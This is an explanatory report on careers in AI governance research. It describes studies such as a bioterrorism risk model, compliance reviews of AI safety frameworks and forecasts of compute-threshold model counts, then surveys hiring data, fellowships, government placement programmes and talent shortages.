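Righetti paid six specialists $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each to review his draft in the spring of 2025. He tried to include specialists with different views. Each reviewer gave a low and a high estimate for every number in the model, saw what those estimates implied, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from the model's result. Righetti circulated the results and the reasons for them, and let reviewers revise their answers.

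The median of all 11 reviewers' overall judgements was an annual risk of 0.1% today and 0.6% in the AI scenario, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti says these figures are somewhat lower than his own estimates but mostly match them, which is fair given how wide everyone's ranges are. But the median for the six specialists alone was 5,000 deaths today and 7,000 with AI. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it suggests the specialists thought AI would add about 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. That difference could matter to a government deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

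Individual reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest, and some gave ranges for the same number that didn't overlap. They had all read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have pulled them towards his figures. He accepted this risk to get better-informed answers, and he could compare these with the results of the survey by Williams and colleagues, where participants hadn't seen his estimates.

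An estimate this uncertain is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. If AI made 10% of science graduates able to make the virus and changed nothing else, the model gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one in a million of those graduates wanted to try but graduates were no more capable than today, it gives fewer than 33,000. If both happened, it gives more than 100,000. A company that tests only whether its AI teaches laboratory skills could therefore miss much of the danger.

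Righetti concluded that AI systems that passed these tests would need targeted safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests, but not measures that gave up AI's benefits for medicine. He compared this to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. His report lists earlier jobs in philanthropy, at the Future of Humanity Institute and advising the British government, but no laboratory work. He made up for that by talking to people who had done it, and he thanks more than 30 people for discussions and interviews over a year. Much of this kind of research consists of finding people who know the answer and asking them good questions.

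### Checking whether companies keep their promises

By May 2025, 12 AI companies had published a safety framework, a document that explains how a company will keep the risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company was following its own rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked how an independent reviewer could find out, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to commission such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance for carrying them out.

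This research involves almost no mathematics. The 14 co-authors, who included people from GovAI, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and the Institute for Law & AI, broke the problem into six questions:

- Who should do the review?
- What information should they see?
- How should they judge compliance?
- What should the public learn?
- Should a failure delay the company's plans?
- How often should reviews happen?

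For each question, they listed the options, compared them using evidence from industries that already have such reviews, and suggested minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions.

For example, they rated six types of firm on five criteria to assess who should do the review. The Big Four accounting firms scored high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Firms that test AI models scored high on knowledge of AI and reputation but had never conducted a compliance review. The co-authors therefore suggested that an ambitious company could hire both a Big Four firm and a model-testing firm.

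They also warned that a reviewer who sells a company other services, including model testing, has a conflict of interest. This complicates the pairing, because firms that test frontier models gained their detailed knowledge of them partly by working with the companies that build them.

Much of the skill is reading documents the way a lawyer would. Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic complies with that sentence whether or not it asks anyone, so no reviewer could find a breach. Homewood and colleagues recommended that companies state what conditions would trigger a consultation.

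They also had to know how organisations behave. Employees might hide problems from a reviewer because they fear their managers, or because a delayed launch would cost them money. A reviewer could leak secrets, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. For each problem, the co-authors looked for a remedy that other industries already use, such as anonymous interviews or records of every file a reviewer opens.

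The ratings are the co-authors' own judgements, and there were few, if any, similar reviews to test them against. A company could also pass a compliance review with a framework too weak to prevent anything. Homewood and colleagues say that whether a framework is good enough is a separate question, which needs a different kind of review.

### Forecasting how many models a rule will cover

Developers keep building larger models, so a law with a fixed computing threshold may be intended to cover a handful of models but eventually cover hundreds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly this would happen under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and a threshold of 10²⁶ that the Biden administration had proposed.

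They began with the total computing power devoted to AI, which was growing 3.4-fold a year by one source's estimate and 6.3-fold a year based on historical data on well-known models. They gave the first figure three times as much weight as the second, for a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing power to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

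Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training total among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one had used about 90% of the total, and the pattern had been fairly stable since 2017. They assumed it would continue. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain numbers, including the share that goes to the largest model.

| Models above the threshold by the end of the year (median) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
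|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |

For 2028, the 90% ranges are 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one. A regulator could respond by hiring more staff or narrowing the rule. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. This would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Whether it would be a better rule depends on whether a model is dangerous because of its absolute size or because it is ahead of the others. A forecast can't determine which.

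To check the method, they used it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their 90% ranges. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast will hold. I find it less convincing because they fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested it on.

The forecasting model's result for 2024 is somewhat more encouraging. It estimated 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had counted 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of the year's largest model in advance. Their data also cover only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

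Iyngkarran Kumar, the lead author, did this work as a Winter Fellow at GovAI, whose fellowships last three months. He needed to write code, handle data and think clearly about uncertainty, but he didn't need to train an AI model.

### When the work needs a technical background

Making forecasts like this one is among the easier parts of technical AI governance for an outsider to learn, but some of the enforcement mechanisms on Reuel and Bucknall's list require an engineer.

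Suppose two governments agree to limit the largest training runs. Each needs to know what the other's chips are doing, but neither wants to reveal its military or commercial secrets. Researchers could design chips that record how much computing they do, or secure hardware that proves a claim about a program without exposing the program. This work requires knowledge of chip design, cryptography or computer security, because a policy expert who can explain why the agreement would be useful can't tell whether a cheat could tamper with the chip.

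Evaluations require programming, some experience with machine learning, and the ability to design a fair experiment. They often also require a specialist, because a machine learning engineer may not know which questions about viruses are dangerous. Information security matters because a ban on exporting a model achieves little if a thief can copy it. Other engineers try to reduce the drawbacks of rules. For example, if a government restricted the release of powerful models, academics could be unable to study them, so an engineer might build a platform that lets academics run experiments on a model without downloading it.

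Other researchers need to understand the technology but don't need to be able to build it. Someone writing about the release of AI models, for example, should know that anyone who can download a model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, at a small fraction of the original training cost. They can learn this without a computer science degree, but a proposal that overlooks it could be useless. 80,000 Hours similarly says that technical questions require technical research skills, and that some ability with data "goes a long way" in certain other projects, though many roles don't require it.

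### What employers ask for

Between March 2023 and March 2026, 540 organisations placed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security on the 80,000 Hours job board. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it requires. The most common tag was research, on 43% of postings, followed by policy, on 24.4%. Both tags appeared on 11.3%, so nearly half of the policy jobs also required research skills, but only about a quarter of the research jobs required policy skills. Many of the other research jobs were for software engineers.

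Employers differ a lot in what they want:

| Postings | Number | Research | Policy | Another common skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | Information security, 20% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% | Software engineering, 24% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% | Outreach, 21% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | Information security, 49% |
| Leadership posts, all employers | 349 | 9% | 34% | Management, 52% |

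The figures for public institutions combine two different kinds of employer. The UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 postings, and it asked for research skills more often than policy skills. The other institutions asked for policy skills in about 75% of their 171 postings and research skills in about 40%. Someone who likes running experiments might therefore prefer the institute to a ministry.

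At AI companies, only 90 of the 645 postings listed policy, while nearly half listed information security. This is partly because the board's category is broad. It includes security engineers who reduce risk by protecting a company's models from theft, but few people would call them governance researchers. The non-profits' demand for outreach is more closely related to governance research, since an organisation that produces research also needs somebody to get it read.

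Only 8.6% of leadership postings were tagged as needing research skills, fewer than for operations, policy or strategy. Research skill evidently isn't the usual qualification for running an organisation, so a researcher who hopes to become a director should probably practise managing people. But the tags record only the most important skills, and a director may still need to tell good research from bad. Ben Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, also co-wrote the paper on compliance reviews.

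All of this comes from one job board, whose staff choose jobs they think could do a lot of good. Employers fill many jobs without advertising them, perhaps especially senior ones. Some postings cover several hires, and others advertise the same job twice. The sorting by employer is rough and leaves out more than half of the postings. The large differences, such as the one between universities and AI companies, are probably real, but a gap of two or three percentage points means little. The number of postings doesn't show how scarce a skill is, because plenty of qualified people may be applying for the most common kind of job.

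### Judgement, writing and degrees

The tags also miss some of the skills that matter most. 80,000 Hours says a policy researcher needs to find important, answerable questions, write clearly for people who might act on the answers, make good decisions with limited information, and seek criticism from people who disagree. Righetti had to do all of these. He narrowed bioterrorism to one kind of attack, chose numbers that experts couldn't agree on, and paid people to find fault with them. Employers can't easily see these skills on a CV either.

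That may be why 80,000 Hours considers previous research experience the most important qualification. It can come from a job, a university course, an internship or an independent project. Time in government or at a think tank also helps, because researchers learn what officials can use. Deep knowledge of a relevant subject, such as administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity, is useful too.

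Some research jobs require a master's degree or a PhD. 80,000 Hours thinks a graduate degree can be useful even when a job doesn't require one, though it takes a lot of time. Its usefulness also depends on the subject. A PhD in computer science or electrical engineering could be close to essential for designing secure chips, but it would have helped much less with the study of compliance reviews. A biologist would have had a head start on Righetti's report but would still have had to learn about terrorism and probability.

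Policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs are also particularly useful as credentials in Washington, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Such a degree is often required or strongly preferred for senior posts, and it can let somebody enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. But a job in industry or technical research that shows knowledge of AI is often worth more than a generic policy background. Officials need to understand the technology well enough to follow the debates, but they don't need to be able to do frontier research. 80,000 Hours thinks the ability to build relationships matters as much as expertise, and suggests that people who find Washington's networking and concern with status draining consider research instead.

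Legal training may be more valuable in this field than the job tags suggest. Only 44 of the 3,654 postings (1.2%) had a legal tag, and of those, more than half also asked for research and about three-fifths asked for policy. Much of the work in the compliance paper was interpreting promises and finding loopholes, which an employer could just as easily list under research or policy. A lawyer who wants to enter the field will probably find more jobs that ask for a researcher who can read rules closely than jobs that ask for a lawyer.

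## How do people get from first interest to a paid post?

Many AI governance employers want people with some research experience, which newcomers usually lack. To fill this gap, non-profits have built a series of courses, fellowships and placements, which people in the field call the talent pipeline. People typically start with a university group or a podcast, then take a short course, then do a research fellowship of about three months, and then move into a job or a placement in government. Many skip stages, repeat them or join halfway.

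### Groups, conferences and courses

Students often first discuss the subject in a university group for effective altruism or AI safety. These groups typically meet weekly to discuss readings on how AI might cause a catastrophe and what people could do about it. Members are unpaid, though donors sometimes support the organisers. Joining depends on curiosity, free evenings and attending a university that has a group, so membership is weak evidence that somebody would be good at the work. It can still be a first step towards the field. Mac Walker, who studied biotechnology at Cambridge, served on the committee of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and later joined a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*.

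Conferences such as Effective Altruism Global focus more on introductions than on teaching. A student can spend a weekend talking to people who already work in the field and find out which programmes to apply to. Donors subsidise many of these events, but people who have never heard of effective altruism are unlikely to attend. Some mid-career professionals start by answering a job advert, discover that they know too little about AI risk to get the job, and then look for a course.

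BlueDot Impact, which runs largely on philanthropic money, offers one of the best-known courses, Frontier AI Governance. It takes six days full time, or longer part time. According to 80,000 Hours, it covers the most capable AI systems, the main debates about governing them, and ways into the field. BlueDot selects its students and wants people who are seriously considering the work. Some former students have gone on to RAND, GovAI and the policy teams of AI companies, though 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many.

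Six days is enough to learn the vocabulary and the main disagreements, but not to master a research agenda like Dafoe's, which would take months. The course is probably most useful for helping people find out whether they want to spend that time.

GovAI runs a slower alternative, a twelve-week, part-time remote Policy Program that combines guided reading with workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it in 2025. GovAI planned to open an autumn 2026 round to congressional staff, federal officials and think tank researchers, who could use what they learn in their current jobs.

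Other newcomers know the technology but not how government works in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that brings technology experts into government, runs a Career Accelerator for them. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes a nine-month remote program that gives each participant a mentor with policy experience, coaching on applications, and training in subjects such as networking and how to get a job in Congress or a federal agency. The program seems to focus more on getting a policy job than on teaching AI.

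### Three months at GovAI

A research fellowship gives a newcomer a supervisor and enough money to live on while they finish one piece of research. For example, Iyngkarran Kumar's forecast of how many AI models a law would cover came out of GovAI's fellowship.

Fellows at GovAI spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with their supervisor, which leaves about ten weeks to carry it out. They meet the supervisor weekly, get comments on unfinished work from the other fellows, and attend seminars and question sessions with experts. They might finish with a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

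In 2026 GovAI added a Summer Fellowship track for people who don't want to be researchers. It had found that the field was short of operations and communications staff, managers, and people who deal with policymakers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists suitable past projects, such as organising an event, planning communications for a new AI safety organisation, or writing memos on a policy that officials were still developing. Applicants have to explain how their project would prepare them for a job in AI governance. The pay and selection stages are the same in both tracks.

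GovAI has no strict degree requirements. It looks for high-quality work, relevant expertise, good judgement about which projects are worth doing, and "team fit", which includes openness to feedback and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". A talented applicant who isn't seriously considering a career in the field might therefore not get in.

All GovAI applicants start with a written application. Those who pass take an automated test of about 20 minutes, and GovAI then pays the remaining candidates to complete a work test at home. The last stage is a remote interview. This order makes sense for an organisation with thousands of applicants, because the automated test costs very little per person, while work tests and interviews take money and staff time.

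London fellows in summer 2026 got £12,000 for the three months, plus help with travel, a desk and weekday lunches. The Washington fellowship pays $21,000. These rates are equivalent to about £48,000 and $84,000 a year, but nobody promises a job afterwards. GovAI can sponsor a temporary visa for London, while GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Washington candidates also need references, and their automated test measures abstract reasoning. Staff in government offices and local think tanks may be able to take part while keeping their jobs. (In that announcement GovAI also traces its founding to Yale University in 2016, before its years at Oxford.)

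In 2025 GovAI ran two cohorts of fellows in London and its first in Washington, but it gives two figures for the total. Its director counted 74, a record, while the training chapter of its annual report gives 81, up 125% on the year before. The higher figure fits better with GovAI's plan to take about 100 fellows in 2026, which it called an increase of nearly 25%.

Some people stay longer as GovAI Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts and can choose their own topics. GovAI supported 15 in 2025, including Aidan Homewood, lead author of the study of compliance reviews, who joined that year. Scholars can also work temporarily for an institution they hope to influence, and some have gone to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology or to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares policies and sets standards. GovAI offered three former scholars more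 permanent posts. One of them, John Halstead, now leads the team that Righetti started to study threats such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate school, in temporary work or in another field, which could include technical AI safety. Fellows who finished in 2025 went to places such as the UK AI Security Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. GovAI chose people who were already able and committed, so the 60% doesn't show how much the fellowship helped. To find out, GovAI would have to follow the candidates it narrowly rejected.

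GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60% of it on people, including the fellows. Its main donors were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

### Similar fellowships

IAPS runs a fellowship, as do Pivotal and ERA, two British programmes that pair newcomers with research mentors. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) focuses mostly on technical safety but also has governance streams. Brendan Halstead, for example, was a MATS scholar with the AI Futures Project and modelled the growth of AI capabilities to inform proposals for international agreements and compute governance. Compute governance means monitoring or regulating AI development through the supply and use of AI chips.

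The 27 people in the 2025 IAPS fellowship had very different backgrounds. One was a student at Georgetown University. Another, Andrea Fiegl, had more than 20 years of experience, including running an office at the US Agency for International Development, and had started her career as an aide to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

At least six of the 27 mention an earlier fellowship or training programme in AI safety or governance in their short biographies, and three of those six had been fellows at GovAI. So these programmes don't always lead straight to a job. Some people move from one fellowship to another, known in the field as "fellowship hopping", often because they are applying for permanent posts and not getting them.

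### How Horizon places people in government

Horizon's main programme pays experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work full time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a Washington think tank. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, according to the call reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

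Horizon asks candidates to answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. They need to know their technology, whether from a job, a course or serious study on their own, but Horizon doesn't ask for policy experience. It expected to make most of its offers by the end of November.

Training begins in January and takes about ten weeks, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It is remote and part time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and how to analyse a policy and write a memo about it, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of experts.

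In April and May, fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. A place on the fellowship doesn't guarantee a post, because a host still has to select the fellow, but most fellows get more than one offer and nearly all find a match. They usually start in the summer, about a year after applying.

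| Level | Typical experience | Length of placement | Salary, per year | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months, may be renewable | $130,000 | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months, may be renewable | $190,000 or more | Executive branch, Congress or think tanks |

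Fellows at every level also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows who stay for a second year can change hosts, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

Horizon pays the salary, but the host office supervises and directs the work. The office gets an extra expert without using its own salary budget, which has led to a political dispute. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on US tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, a foundation with close ties to Coefficient Giving. More recent grants may be missing because the filings appear with a delay.

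The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and 2026, when it began training another 35. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator, found in an earlier assessment for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Their answers are better evidence that Horizon made a difference than the job figures are, though fellows may be generous about a programme that launched their careers.

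### TechCongress and Talos

TechCongress does something similar, but only for Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years on the staff of a Democratic House member, because he had struggled to find anyone who could answer his technology questions. He copied the idea from a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. By early 2026 TechCongress had placed 140 technologists, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The 15 fellows in its latest group got an introduction to how Congress works before starting in House and Senate offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists AI, cybersecurity and export controls among their subjects.

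Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked on a bill to extend broadband and helped write an antitrust report. She also found that seniority and committee seats mattered more than good ideas, which she might not have learned by writing reports from outside. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department, then spent 2025 helping set up a non-profit.

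Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress fellows move into public service or non-profits. This isn't directly comparable with Horizon's 90% or GovAI's 60%, because the three programmes count different things. GovAI counts only longer-term jobs in AI governance a year later, while the TechCongress figure would presumably include a fellow who joined a housing charity.

The Talos Fellowship prepares people for AI policy careers in the EU by combining training with placements, often at think tanks. A think tank placement is less direct than working in a congressional office, but it lets newcomers meet officials and learn how the EU makes rules.

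### A lawyer and an engineer

Bruna Avellar took a master's degree in public international law at Leiden University. She worked at an international law firm on litigation involving states, and at the United Nations in New York and Geneva. She then became an AI governance fellow at Pivotal, where she studied how buyers evade export controls on semiconductors and what role Brazil could play in governing AI. In 2025 she joined the IAPS fellowship. Her legal training was still useful in the new field because export controls are legal rules that people try to get around.

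Dave Banerjee came to AI governance from technical work. He attended ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in machine learning for AI safety, and investigated whether language models behave worse when they believe they are superintelligent. Through SPAR, a research programme, he then estimated what it would cost to hack an Nvidia H100, a chip that companies use to train AI. That cost matters to any government that hopes to rely on chips to report how they are used. He later studied compute governance as a summer fellow at GovAI, and IAPS also lists him as a 2025 fellow.

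Avellar went through at least two programmes and Banerjee four. Both applied their existing skills to new questions, which is probably quicker than starting again as a student. But their biographies stop in 2025, when both were still fellows.

### Other ways in

People could reach the same jobs through a policy master's degree instead of these programmes. The degree teaches subjects such as economics and statistics, and students meet classmates who will later work across government. It is a good choice for people who aren't sure they want to specialise in AI. But students usually have to pay for it, and a general course may include very little about AI.

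Another route is a salaried junior post at a general think tank. Assistants may spend much of their time organising events and taking notes, but they also meet officials and can publish under their own names. When a senior colleague joins the government, they sometimes bring an assistant with them. Joshua Turner, who studied computer science and mathematics, built a record in AI policy at two older Washington think tanks before he joined the IAPS fellowship. He published on California's AI rules at the Brookings Institution and was an intern at the other.

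80,000 Hours describes a common path in Congress that starts on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI. The staffer later moves to a committee, where staff do more of the drafting. Working on a campaign can also lead to a job if the candidate wins. Almost all of these posts are partisan, and even a past donation can rule someone out for jobs with the other party. State government jobs are less competitive, and states move faster, although a federal law could override what they do.

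80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because it usually takes a long time to become senior. The civil service works better for people who already have rank or expertise. Oliver Ritchie led the British Treasury team that advised the Chancellor on Covid-19, then worked on frontier AI regulation at GovAI and became a senior fellow at IAPS. He already knew how ministers make decisions when he moved into AI.

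Governments have entry schemes too. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reports that 17 technologists would spend a year at ten US federal agencies in 2026. Two would join the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which works on AI standards, but others would join offices that handle passports or geothermal energy. The scheme isn't especially secure. *WIRED* reported in February 2025 that the administration had dismissed some of the scheme's fellows.

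The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, teaches AI policy to people who already work in government. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career congressional and administration staff. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy, describes staffers who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing else. Trained staffers can use what they learn immediately, while people who study the subject first still have to find a post.

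### Why fellowships became the usual way in

Fellowships help people get paid posts mainly because they let an employer watch somebody work. An employer can learn little about a candidate's judgement from a CV, and not much more from a short work test. Over three months, a supervisor finds out whether the fellow can pick a manageable topic, change course when it fails and finish on time. If the fellow is unsuited to research, the contract ends without a dismissal.

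AI governance is a young field, and few applicants for its jobs have held one before. A law firm can judge applicants by the firms they have worked for, but AI governance employers have to rely more on references from fellowship supervisors. Fellowships also let people find out whether they like the work before giving up another career.

Another reason government offices take fellows is that they can't match what AI companies pay. Someone who would never take a permanent job on a congressional salary may accept a one-year fellowship, particularly if a non-profit is paying. Moore recalls that people in the technology industry doubted he would find anyone willing to give up a high salary and put on a tie. He did find people, and 80,000 Hours now ranks fellowships among the best ways into policy.

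The system is harder on people who can't move to London or Washington for three months without a job lined up afterwards, such as parents, carers and people with mortgages. Employers who rely on it too heavily will miss some of them. The system also gives candidates a reason to collect fellowships, although a second one probably tells an employer less than the first did. Somebody who has finished one and still can't find a job might do better to spend the next three months gaining what their applications lack, such as statistical skills or experience in a government office.

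## How hard is it to get in, and who is in short supply?

AI governance fellowships reject most applicants, yet some still have unfilled places. Some employers get hundreds of applications for a job and can't find anyone to hire. The most likely explanation is that the field has plenty of beginners and too few people who can train them.

### How many people work in the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated from a detailed count that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers were in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The non-technical side seems to have grown fivefold in three years, although part of that growth may come from a longer list of organisations.

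McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount by checking its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then making what he calls an intuitive guess. The largest employer on his non-technical list is the European AI Office, with 50 people, followed by GovAI with 40. The AI Office is a regulator, and about 80 of the other people on the list work for groups he classes as advocacy. On these figures, only a few hundred people can have AI governance research as their main job. But his published table leaves out RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law and AI, and Anthropic's policy staff, so the true number could well be higher.

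One commenter suspected that McAleese's 2025 count was too low, perhaps by 50% to 100%, but that range isn't well supported. The commenter extrapolated from McAleese's new figures for past years, which were consistently higher than his old ones. McAleese replied that he had changed his method. The old model assumed that every organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives an organisation its present size from the year it was founded. This change would raise the past figures even if he had missed nobody.

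There is no reliable count of the people working in the field in 2026. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviewed about three years of writing on hiring, listed a dependable headcount among the things somebody should publish. The latest estimate she considered high-quality was from 2023. Counting is hard partly because many people who work on AI rules are in ministries, universities and companies that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and some of them spend only a day or two a week on it. Even for AI companies alone, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) gave only a rough estimate, that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

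### The odds of getting a place

Zurek found much more information about technical fellowships than about governance ones. Many technical programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to her then-unpublished research. According to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, Anthropic's programme had 32 participants and more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, so its acceptance rate was at most 1.6%. The guide's guess for full-time technical fellowships in general is 3% to 10%, but it doesn't have exact rates for each one.

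Applying these percentages to governance would be a mistake. Zurek identified roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships in the existential risk community. She says most get plenty of applications but gives no acceptance rate. Her best guess for the number of people who finish one each year is in the mid-hundreds. This seems reasonable, since GovAI alone planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026.

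People finishing governance fellowships seem to outnumber new jobs. McAleese estimated that the non-technical field grows by about 30% a year, which on a base of 500 means roughly 150 new posts. If 500 people finish a governance fellowship each year, that is more than three for every new post. This ratio probably overstates the competition, because people also leave jobs, some fellows go to congressional offices and ministries that McAleese didn't count, and anyone who does two fellowships is counted twice. The technical side looks even more crowded, because Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026, about four times the number who worked in that field the year before.

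Past fellows have done better than this comparison suggests. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of technical and governance programmes, and Zurek takes it to show that around 80% went on to work in AI safety. Clay calls the results directional. He worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, used his own judgement to decide who counted, and could include only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field have less reason to do. Many of these alumni also looked for work when fewer fellows were competing for jobs, so the chance for someone starting in 2026 may be lower than 80%.

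Applying to several programmes helps, but less than it would if selection were random. If each of ten programmes took 3% of applicants at random, someone who applied to all ten would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer. In practice, the same strengths and weaknesses show up in every application, so strong candidates have a better than 26% chance and weak candidates a worse one.

Getting in still involves a fair amount of luck. Zurek notes that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that staff with thousands of applications to read can't spend long on each. Programmes that look alike may also select for different things. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that somebody is unsuited to the work, though ten rejections after close review are harder to dismiss.

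This may also partly explain why at least a few governance programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek suggests they had trouble finding applicants who met their basic requirements. But a programme that reads applications in a hurry will also turn away some people who do meet them, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### Why employers can't take more beginners

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most of their organisations did technical work. MATS chose them from its own knowledge of the field, and the report gives Teichman's impressions, not a count of the answers.

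The technical organisations' main problem was a shortage of senior people to supervise. Suppose a research group has three senior staff, and each can look after two juniors properly. It can take six juniors. If a donor offers the money for another six, the group can't use it until it finds three more senior people, and every other group is looking for them as well. Meanwhile, juniors who can't get a first job don't become senior. (Some of the larger organisations had a duller problem, which was that their own rules on headcount stopped them from hiring even when they had the capacity.)

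Employers respond by hiring only people who need very little supervision. They want someone who can choose a sensible project and finish it alone. To judge this, they rely on having worked with the candidate before or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. MATS found that these counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless to these employers because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

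This is a reasonable way to avoid bad hires, but it favours people who already know someone in the field. A civil servant with 15 years of good work may have excellent references from people no AI governance employer has heard of. MATS suggests that mentors write standardised evaluations of their fellows, covering qualities such as judgement, speed and independence. That would help people who have already got into a fellowship, but it wouldn't do much for the civil servant.

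Employers also disagreed about how long they need to observe a candidate. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. MATS runs fellowships, so it has an interest in finding that extended observation is valuable, but the demand for shorter trials doesn't support its usual format.

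AI may make it harder for beginners to get in. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers get more out of AI tools and are better at noticing when the output is bad. It isn't obvious that this applies to governance. Junior policy researchers who mostly summarise documents do seem at risk, though those who spend their days talking to officials are less so.

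### Who is in short supply in governance

MATS spoke to fewer governance employers, so its findings about them are based on a small sample. These employers said candidates most lacked knowledge of how government works and experience working in it. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what powers a regulator has. For instance, someone who wants a federal agency to test AI models has to know whether the agency already has the authority or needs a new law from Congress.

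People can learn the formal part of this from books, but judging when a proposal has a chance, or working with an opponent who will support half of it, is much harder to learn that way. The employers thought people learned these skills far better by spending time in a congressional office or an agency than by doing a policy project in isolation. This is a point in favour of placements such as Horizon's over another research fellowship, at least for somebody who can already do research.

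Zurek reaches similar conclusions. According to unpublished data that she saw, governance organisations badly need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. A 2023 survey found that think tanks, non-profits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda of their own. Both findings could be true, since the field has grown a lot since 2023 and has more proposals to carry out. Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months when she published her review, and she says that governance is the part of it she is least sure about. She found almost no public information on what governance organisations want to hire, even though the field encourages many people to join it.

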